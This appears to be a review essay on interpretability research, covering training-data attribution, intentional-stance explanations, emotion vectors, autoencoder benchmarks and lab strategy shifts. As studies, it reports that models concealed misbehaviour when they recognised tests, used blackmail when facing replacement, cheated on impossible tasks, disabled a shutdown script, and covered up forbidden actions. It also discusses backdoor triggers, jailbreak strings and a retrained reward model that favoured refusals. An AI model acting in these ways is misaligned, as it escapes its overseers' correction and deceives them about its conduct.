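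The most practical results come from asking which training examples cause a behaviour. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) studied a nine-billion-parameter reward model that should have scored answers by quality but favoured long answers with elaborate formatting.

The researchers let the model's weights wander near their trained values and, for each training example, calculated

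susceptibility = −covariance(loss on test questions, loss on the example − average training loss).

The susceptibility is positive if versions of the model that do better on the example tend to do worse on the test questions. In that case, giving the example more weight in training should raise the loss on those questions. The team calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs of answers, reweighted the pairs to counteract the bias, and retrained the model.

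The new model relied less on style, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the worse answer had the more elaborate style and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the better answer did. The team chose the weights using the same benchmark, so these results are not independent evidence that the bias would disappear elsewhere. On another benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

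As a side effect of retraining, accuracy on the easiest comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for some sensitive requests that deserve an answer. The researchers suspected that discouraging long answers had also discouraged full answers where the alternative was a brief refusal. The training data contained 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. An ablation confirmed that a small class of pairs like these caused most of the drop.

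The method also shows some promise for larger models. The new weights for the training pairs reduced the bias in versions with two billion and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, though they worked less well on a model from a different family. If weights can be reused this way for more behaviours, developers could do the computationally demanding analysis on a small model and use the results to retrain a larger one.

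### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a broader theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. It would describe training by its overall quantities instead of following every weight. They want it to start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments can test.

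Their evidence comes from five areas of research:

- simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly
- mathematical limits, such as infinitely wide networks
- simple laws, including those that relate a model's loss to its size and training data
- methods for separating out the effects of settings such as the learning rate
- patterns that recur across different networks and tasks

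An example from the first area shows how a theory can explain stages of training without examining a finished network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, a and b, and has to learn that their product should be s. If both weights start at the same small value and training follows the slope of the squared error in tiny steps, the product w = ab changes according to

rate of change of w = 2w(s − w).

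Learning is slow at first because w is small, then speeds up, and levels off as w approaches s. If the network separately learns a strong pattern with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1, both starting from w = 0.001, it has learned only 3% of the weak pattern by the time it has learned 90% of the strong one. The theory predicts the order and timing of these stages from the strength of the patterns in the data.

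Language models are much less tidy and only learn increasingly complex approximations of the data. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this theory does not explain the stages in which λ fell.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They expect each to help the other, and do not propose learning mechanics as a replacement for decomposition. They mainly want to predict averages, and say the theory should not try to describe everything. This narrower aim makes success more likely, and a developer could use such a theory to estimate how well a larger model will predict text. But two models with the same average performance may respond very differently to a particular user.

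### Questions about a particular model

Suppose a new model refuses many harmless requests. Estimates of λ from saved checkpoints might help show when the model changed, and susceptibilities might identify the examples that made it refuse. Neither would show how the network produces a refusal, but a developer who can correct the data and retrain may not need to know. This approach is particularly useful for behaviours that arise from thousands of small effects across the network, where a circuit would be too large to read.

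However, the behaviour may come from something the theory doesn't cover. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework does not yet explain abilities that come from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant or agent. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open question which overall measurements distinguish training runs that produce harmless models from those that might produce deceptive ones. It suggests the loss and λ as candidates.

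Those two measurements could miss a hidden behaviour. For example, a group of neurons might become active only when a secret phrase appears, and then make the model lie. If the phrase is absent from the data used to calculate the loss, small changes to those neurons' weights don't affect the loss. These weights count as free in the theory, so they add nothing to λ. Susceptibilities have a similar weakness, because researchers need test questions that bring out a behaviour before they can trace it to the training data.

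## Explaining a model by its beliefs and goals

When an AI agent deletes a file, the most useful explanation may be that it believed the file was a duplicate and was trying to free up space. People explain one another's behavior in much the same way. The explanation cites a belief and a goal without identifying which parts of the network hold them. Philosophers have long disputed what makes such explanations true. Recently, researchers have looked for traits, characters and emotion-like states inside commercial language models and tested whether these explain what the models do.

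### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from its material and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

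A chess position usually allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. Someone who assumes that a chess program wants to win can therefore rule out most moves without seeing its code.

Dennett thinks that a system has beliefs only if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs than that. A lectern behaves as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett argues that attributing this belief and desire to it adds no predictive power, because people already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. Whether the strategy succeeds is an objective fact, even though people have to adopt it to see the pattern. *Real Patterns* compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are not pieces of an object but still help people predict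 when it will tip over.

### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

A belief explains an action only in combination with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because they want the light on and believe that the switch controls it. Similarly, an agent that deletes a log file may want to save space and believe that the file is useless, or want to hide a mistake and believe that the file records it. If the agent leaves much larger useless files alone, the first explanation becomes less plausible, unless the agent didn't know about those files. Davidson held that an interpreter can attribute a belief only as part of a whole pattern of attitudes and behaviour, a view called holism.

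Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows neither a speaker's language nor the speaker's beliefs. The interpreter needs the beliefs to work out what the words mean, and the meanings to work out the beliefs. Davidson's solution, a principle of charity, is to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, such as whether a rabbit is present. The interpreter then adjusts beliefs and meanings together until they fit everything the speaker does.

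Several interpretations may fit an agent's observed behavior equally well. Davidson considered this harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. But the comparison works only if the interpretations agree about what the agent would do in every situation. If one implies that the agent will delete evidence tomorrow and another implies that it won't, at least one is wrong.

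### Why the explanations stay short

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Earth. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they correctly predict each movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But they miss a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The description "the broker ordered 500 shares" covers all of these movements in a few words.

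An explanation of a chess program's move, such as "it moved the queen because it wanted to win and expected the move to succeed", omits the implementation, so it does not have to be longer for a program with a billion parameters than for one with a million.

The more a system can do, the longer a full list of its beliefs and goals becomes. Dennett allows a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on. A thermostat that also bought its own fuel from the cheapest dealer would need many more. Larger language models can usually do more than small ones, so their full lists would be longer too, though explaining one action might still take only a few beliefs and goals.

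The intentional stance gives less precise predictions. It may predict that a politician will side with the unions, but not the exact words of the speech. Dennett accepts that it also does not explain how the machinery produces sensible behaviour.

### A log of a system's thoughts

Most interpretability research looks for concepts, but the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that concepts are not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or a rule against it. Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. Researchers therefore need to identify the system's propositional attitudes, which combine a proposition with an attitude to it,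 such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence.

Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which one system records another's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A better log would also show which attitudes led to which others and the mechanism responsible for each. No log could include every attitude, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless similar statements. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active or most important.

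To decide what an internal state represents, researchers can ask what it carries information about, or how the system uses it. If a state is active whenever the input contains a cat, and strengthening it makes the system talk about cats, both kinds of evidence suggest that it represents cats. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. Chalmers assesses four existing methods:

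| Method | What it contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Finds activations that matter for a stated fact | Handles one fact at a time and does not yet cover goals or probabilities |
| Probing | Reads whether a chosen proposition is true in the model's picture of the world | Usually needs a separate probe, and known right answers, for each proposition |
| Sparse autoencoders | List active concepts that nobody chose in advance | Do not show how concepts combine into propositions, or which attitude applies |
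| Written chain of thought | Gives whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Can be inaccurate or incomplete, and applies only to models that reason this way |

Causal tracing disrupts a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower", then uses activation patching to find which activations restore the answer "Paris". In 2022, researchers used this method to edit a model so that it placed the tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to travel to Rome to see the tower but did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed something less robust than a person's belief.

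In 2024, Feng and colleagues developed the most promising way to combine concepts. They used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name and country the model had bound together, for instance that Greg lives in Italy. This works only for kinds of facts chosen in advance. Natural language autoencoders have since turned activations into sentences without anyone having to choose the kinds of facts first, which is closer to what a thought log requires. But those sentences contain many made-up details, and a thought log would also have to distinguish reliably between goals and beliefs.

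Chalmers expects the project to take decades. He avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by defining attitudes broadly enough that even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

### Explaining a model by its character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) attribute beliefs and goals to a character instead of to the network. To predict human writing, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds behave. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues hold that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the trained model behaves.

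To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would respond that way. This helps explain emergent misalignment, a surprising result in which a model trained to write insecure code also expresses a wish to harm people or take over the world. A person who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely than most to be malicious. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. The explanation fits both results, but they were already known, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

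Evidence from inside models also supports this view. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening or suppressing it changed how often the model misbehaved. Another team found a direction in a model's activations that was associated with the Assistant and was present before the model was trained as an assistant. Steering the model away from that direction seemed to make it stop identifying itself as an AI.

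### Emotion-like states

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for states resembling emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which made about 205,000 stories in total. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

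The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional words. In a prompt where a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, raising the dose to a dangerous level increased the activation of the "afraid" vector and decreased that of the "calm" one, though little else in the prompt changed.

The team also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, a chess-style rating. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, while "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity chosen half the time over an equally rated one would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

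The vectors also affected dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs when it faced replacement in fictional scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the opposite way reduced the rate to zero. Moderate steering towards "anger" also increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed an executive's affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

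In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, steering the model toward "desperate" made it cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. In those cases, someone judging the model's state from its tone would have missed the cause.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these are functional emotions. In humans, the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in different people and situations, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like a concept of fear. Fear also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and they see no such changes in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood, though the model can use earlier activations.

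The claim that Claude's processing is not reorganised needs more evidence. Goldenberg and Gross point out that each pass through the network has a fixed structure. But a transformer's attention patterns depend on its activations, so researchers could measure whether steering with "afraid" narrows them. Predicting blackmail depends little on whether the vector represents an emotion or only a concept of one. The distinction matters more if people assume that the rest of human psychology applies too, for example that a desperate model will calm down after a break.

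### Where the explanations can fail

Attributing a belief or goal to a model can fit everything the model has done and still fail to predict what it will do in a new situation. In the Jacobian lens experiment, Sonnet 4.5 at first never attempted blackmail. That behaviour fits a model that refuses to blackmail anyone, but it also fits one that refuses only when it suspects a test. Sonnet 4.5's restraint depended partly on recognising the test, which observers could not have learned from that behaviour alone.

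Psychological explanation fails for some inputs. Dennett notes that nobody can predict from an alarm clock's design how it will behave when full of liquid helium. Similarly, researchers in 2023 used an optimisation algorithm to find strings of near-gibberish that made models comply with harmful requests. No plausible belief or goal explains why those strings work, and Marks and colleagues attribute their effect to faults in the network that distort how it simulates its character.

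Two models may also behave alike for different reasons. Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical model, trained to keep users engaged, that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters wants to maximise engagement, but the system as a whole pursues it. At the extremes, the network might have alien goals of its own and only pretend to be the Assistant, or it might be a neutral simulator with no goals beyond those of its characters.

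A coin-flip experiment illustrates how hard it is to choose between these views. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a dice problem, which the model likes, and a plan to poison a city's water, which it does not. When asked to continue the user's text, the model gave 88% probability to "heads", which led to the dice problem, and 1% to "tails". Before assistant training, the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across 50 variations. The Assistant's preferences had therefore influenced text in the user's voice, but Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle where those preferences reside.

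Williams and colleagues argue that researchers can still learn a lot about which mechanism a model uses from its behaviour, if they study edge cases and how the model fails as well as whether it succeeds at a task. This is often the easiest approach, but it works only when the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

Human categories such as belief may also fit models badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it was true, answered "No", and then corrected itself. It is unclear what the model believed when it answered. Dennett thinks that when people contradict themselves in this way, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to play a consistent character and failed, as a writer might. That may be right, but if researchers can explain every strange answer as a failure to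 play the character, no answer will count against the theory. They would have to say in advance which mistakes come from the character and which from the network.

Chalmers is willing to replace belief and desire with more precise categories if AI systems need them. He expects some version of one principle to survive: a system acts in ways it represents as leading to its goals. People would have little reason to talk about a system's goals if it did not follow this principle even roughly.

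### When researchers have to look inside

Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis posed a version of the problem in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a person. No one knows that much about a human brain, but developers can record every activation in a network, so Lewis's version is much closer to their situation.

Choosing between two explanations of an agent's behaviour doesn't always require access to its internals. If one implies that the agent will keep a backup and the other implies that it won't, researchers can run a harmless trial to choose between them. Internal evidence becomes necessary when the explanations make different predictions only about situations that are too dangerous or rare to create, or that the agent would recognise as tests. Two interpretations can give the same predictions about nearly everything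 an AI agent does, but different ones about whether it would resist being shut down. That difference matters in practice, whereas Dennett thought that radically different interpretations of the same person were a negligible problem, because people interact with the world in so many ways.

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model without fully decomposing it. They found the emotion vectors by averaging activations, and a single direction was enough to change how often the model cheated. Distinguishing a goal from a belief is harder because the same proposition can be the content of either. Suppose an agent represents that a company's database will be deleted. Evidence that the database is safe should weaken this representation if it is a prediction, but should make the agent look for another way to delete the database if it is a goal. To find out which it is without running the dangerous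 scenario, researchers would have to use circuit discovery to trace what produces the representation and what later steps use it.

That search could fail even if the attribution is correct. Dennett warns that a real pattern in behaviour does not guarantee a matching pattern in the brain, with a separate state for each belief. If a model's goals were spread across its whole network, decomposition might find no part that represented them, but that would not prove the model had no such goals.

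## Comparative tests and what laboratories decided

If a decomposition captures the concepts a model uses, it should help with practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests or changing what the model writes about. In 2025, several teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on tasks like these, and the simpler methods usually did better. Partly because of these results, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stopped aiming for complete explanations of networks. Anthropic announced a similar change a year later, citing an urgent need for safety work.

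### Detecting harmful requests

In work published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training) disguised it. They expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder features to rely on central concepts such as danger and violence. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it seemed more likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples and fail on new kinds of prompts.

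The linear probe identified harmful prompts from new sources better than the classifiers built on autoencoder features. Both kinds of classifier were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The probe scored 0.999, meaning that it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. Classifiers that used a single feature did worse. Those that used five or more were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but less reliable on new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations helped, but not enough to match the probe.

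A classifier limited to a few features has an obvious handicap, but the autoencoder itself had also lost information. The team showed this by training linear probes on its reconstructions, with no limit on which numbers they could use:

| Linear probe trained on | Score on familiar prompts | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Reconstructions | 0.998 | 0.95 |
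| Reconstructions after retraining on chats | 0.998 | 0.96 |

On new prompts, the probe on the first set of reconstructions misordered about one pair in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. What the autoencoder failed to reconstruct therefore mattered most for unfamiliar prompts, the ones a safety filter most needs to handle.

Features did help the team check its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, so the scores understate what the features contributed.

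### Whether the probing tests were fair

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared autoencoder features with standard classifiers on many more datasets. Features occasionally did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. The study also found simpler ways to discover flaws in a dataset, such as looking at the texts that most activate a linear probe. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the same researchers, leaves open the possibility that better autoencoders will do what current ones cannot.

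Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect decomposition might be outperformed in tests like these. The tests measured whether a classifier generalises better when it can use only a few concepts, and that restriction might not help even if every concept is right. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features. In an earlier experiment, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. Researchers corrected it by removing the features related to gender, without using any labelled examples that separated gender from profession.

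Simply deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it looked, but still expects features to help when developers can't collect data that isolates the problem. This is a good defence of features in principle, but it does not explain the probes' poor scores on reconstructions, because those probes could use everything the autoencoder had kept.

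### Steering a model towards a concept

Steering might suit features better, since each one comes with a direction that researchers can strengthen. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on the versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters. They drew 500 concepts for each task from existing descriptions of autoencoder features. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the researchers calculated

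overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method that mentions bridges in every answer but ignores the instruction scores 0.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Autoencoder features did worse than a simple difference between average activations, at steering and at detecting concepts in text. The simple method needs labelled examples, but generating the 144 for each concept cost less than one cent. An autoencoder's main advantage, that it needs no labels, therefore matters little when someone already knows which concept they want.

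Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The benchmark also relied on automatic descriptions of the features, so a good feature with a bad description would fail. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, addressed this problem by matching features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, features in the larger Gemma model steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting.

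This result shows that some features steer well, but it does not overturn the original comparison. The method needs labelled posts, so it loses the advantage of working without labels. It also discards features that seem unlikely to affect the output and keeps only the 50 best matches, which may not include the particular concept someone needs to steer towards.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

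Much of the evidence for tools that read a model's internals comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a model to hide something and an investigator tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders helped in such a game. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that such results depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model. The tools can also develop flaws of their own. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that oracles trained on activations from models hiding a secret word developed blind spots for the concept they were supposed to find.

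Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour that had arisen naturally. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, so the misleading names had evidently caused the error.

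An AI agent ran thousands of such investigations, each with 5 to 15 edits to a prompt. The researchers turned the results into a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. In other versions of the test, Opus could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times.

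None of the three tools improved the predictor's accuracy for Gemma 3 27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor made no difference, nor did leaving Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings overnight. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as a fact the model had memorised, but they misled the predictor often enough to cancel the benefit.

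One reason is that the tools describe what an activation contains, not what it causes. The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour. But among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included a causal link between the two only 0.6% of the time. Circuit tracing, which is designed to find such links, was not tested. The researchers also excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that can intervene could nearly run the experiment itself.

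The test is therefore weak evidence against decomposition in general, but stronger evidence against the idea that a list of active features will explain a model's behaviour. It also shows that researchers can learn a lot about a model without examining its internals. A full investigation costs $1–2 with Claude Opus as the investigator, and a cheaper model can investigate successfully for less than a tenth of that.

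### Where features did better

Sparse autoencoders have won some comparisons. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which autoencoder features gave the best trade-off between stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and preserving its other abilities. These features also seem to detect personal information better, though not when all the text is in English. In an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, they slightly outperformed linear probes. Smith and colleagues regard most such wins as niche or contrived, and point out that a regular expression is a simple concept, easy for an autoencoder to capture.

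The stronger case for features is that they can reveal things nobody was looking for. Researchers using an autoencoder to study false answers came across features that were active on people and things the model could recall facts about. Strengthening or suppressing these features made the model invent answers to questions it couldn't answer, or say "I don't know" to easy ones. Similar methods revealed that a model can plan ahead. It is hard to train a probe for a mechanism nobody has thought of, so the benchmarks above do not measure this kind of success. However, nobody has shown that methods that take less compute would have failed to find the same things.

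### Google DeepMind's change of plan

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a concrete problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence, finding a measurable version of it in current models, and trying the simplest methods first. They regret spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of autoencoders, because nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to become useful.

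Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% in the company's existing alignment tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers steered it away from that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoder features did no better, although Nanda and colleagues would have expected them to.

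Another example needed no access to the model's internals. While working through a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Some of the team's reasons concern scale and would apply even if researchers had decades. Features can be spread over several layers, and agents act over many steps, each partly random. Reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing, and backup components make interventions hard to interpret. Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete with ordinary ones. The team suspects that networks combine some readable structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that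 researchers have made progress only on the readable part.

Another reason is that the team wants its research to pay off within about ten years, and it gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. But the team would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it found that research with no practical test could easily mislead it.

The announcement describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and does not call it impossible. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has been more pessimistic elsewhere. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

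### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team published its own announcement, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), on 3 December 2026. For years the team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, including work that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

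Developers may soon learn less from models' written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve problems without writing out its reasoning won't necessarily hide anything, but if it does, monitors that read its reasoning will have less evidence.

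This weakens one argument for simple methods. In 2025, reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to form the right hypothesis about its resistance to shutdown, but the same approach might fail on a newer model. It also limits what we can infer about the future from the comparative tests. The tools for reading activations did not help Opus 4.8 when it already had an informative transcript, but they could be much more useful when the transcript reveals little, though that remains to be shown.

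The other main reason is that real incidents now need explaining. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted and what influenced its decision, and they can't wait for a complete account of the network.

These reasons are about urgency, and they would be just as strong if decomposition worked on large models but took 20 years. Anthropic's decision is therefore much weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's that decomposition fails at scale. Some of Google DeepMind's objections may prove temporary. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in large models are already easy to interpret, researchers could avoid the reconstruction errors of a learned dictionary, but they would still have to deal with backup components and long tasks.

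### The case for complete understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, published a defence of the older goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares current methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. The messages give small, sometimes misleading clues, whereas a proper debugger lets the programmer see at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems, because developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it is about to stop working.

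Gao rejects the criticism that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can measure whether descriptions of features are good enough to replace the real activations, and whether a circuit survives causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests available, so there is plenty of room to measure progress. The 2022 circuit for copying names in GPT-2 Small contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

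That is a large improvement, but the newer circuits come from small models trained to be sparse. Gao hopes that an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, would teach researchers enough to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. This is possible, but the gap between GPT-2 and current models is very large, and the approach works only if the lessons from each model make the next one much easier.

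A critic who replied to the post thinks humans can't fully understand AI systems, because the systems absorb so much of the world's detail. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network. The critic sees little difference between ambitious and pragmatic work if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable. Another reader defends the ambitious goal, arguing that a model may learn to evade any simple signal developers train it against, while a deeper understanding might let them correct the cause of the problem.

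### Understanding and task scores

The forum essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* claims that Google DeepMind's approach combines the disadvantages of both sides. Researchers who study a model's internals have to compete with methods that skip that extra work. Projects then survive because they improve a score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, which can describe thoughts that are not in the activation and can't show which part of the activation led to its description.

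Nanda and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, noting that a task can itself measure understanding, for instance if researchers have to find a hidden goal or predict the effect of an intervention. But their best example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, supports the essay. They describe it as more a way of controlling the model than of understanding it. The project also began with curiosity about what would happen if the model believed it was in real use, not with a score to improve. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, so practical tests seem better suited to judging ideas than to producing them.

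Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and one of the researchers behind AxBench, had responded to a broader group of sceptics in August 2025 in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). Some sceptics think networks are too complex to explain. Potts replies that biologists are not discouraged by having to study systems they did not build, and that a network is at least a closed system that people can inspect completely. Others think AI can progress without theories, and Potts answers that structural engineers need models of wind. Analysis has also already led to better AI systems. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve an alternative to the transformer.

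Potts found the safety objection hardest to answer. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody traced a circuit. "I still don't have a success story to point to here", Potts wrote. Anthropic's audits have since produced some successes, including steering Sonnet 4.5 and finding the faulty training data that made Opus 4.6 reply in the wrong language. But both depended mainly on methods that treat an activation as a whole.

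Potts would rely on adversarial testing of a model's behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for the long term, if personally responsible for judging the model's risks. Potts expected that behavioural tests would inevitably start to fail as the stakes rose and the situations became more adversarial. Sonnet 4.5's misleading score of 0% was an early example of such a failure.
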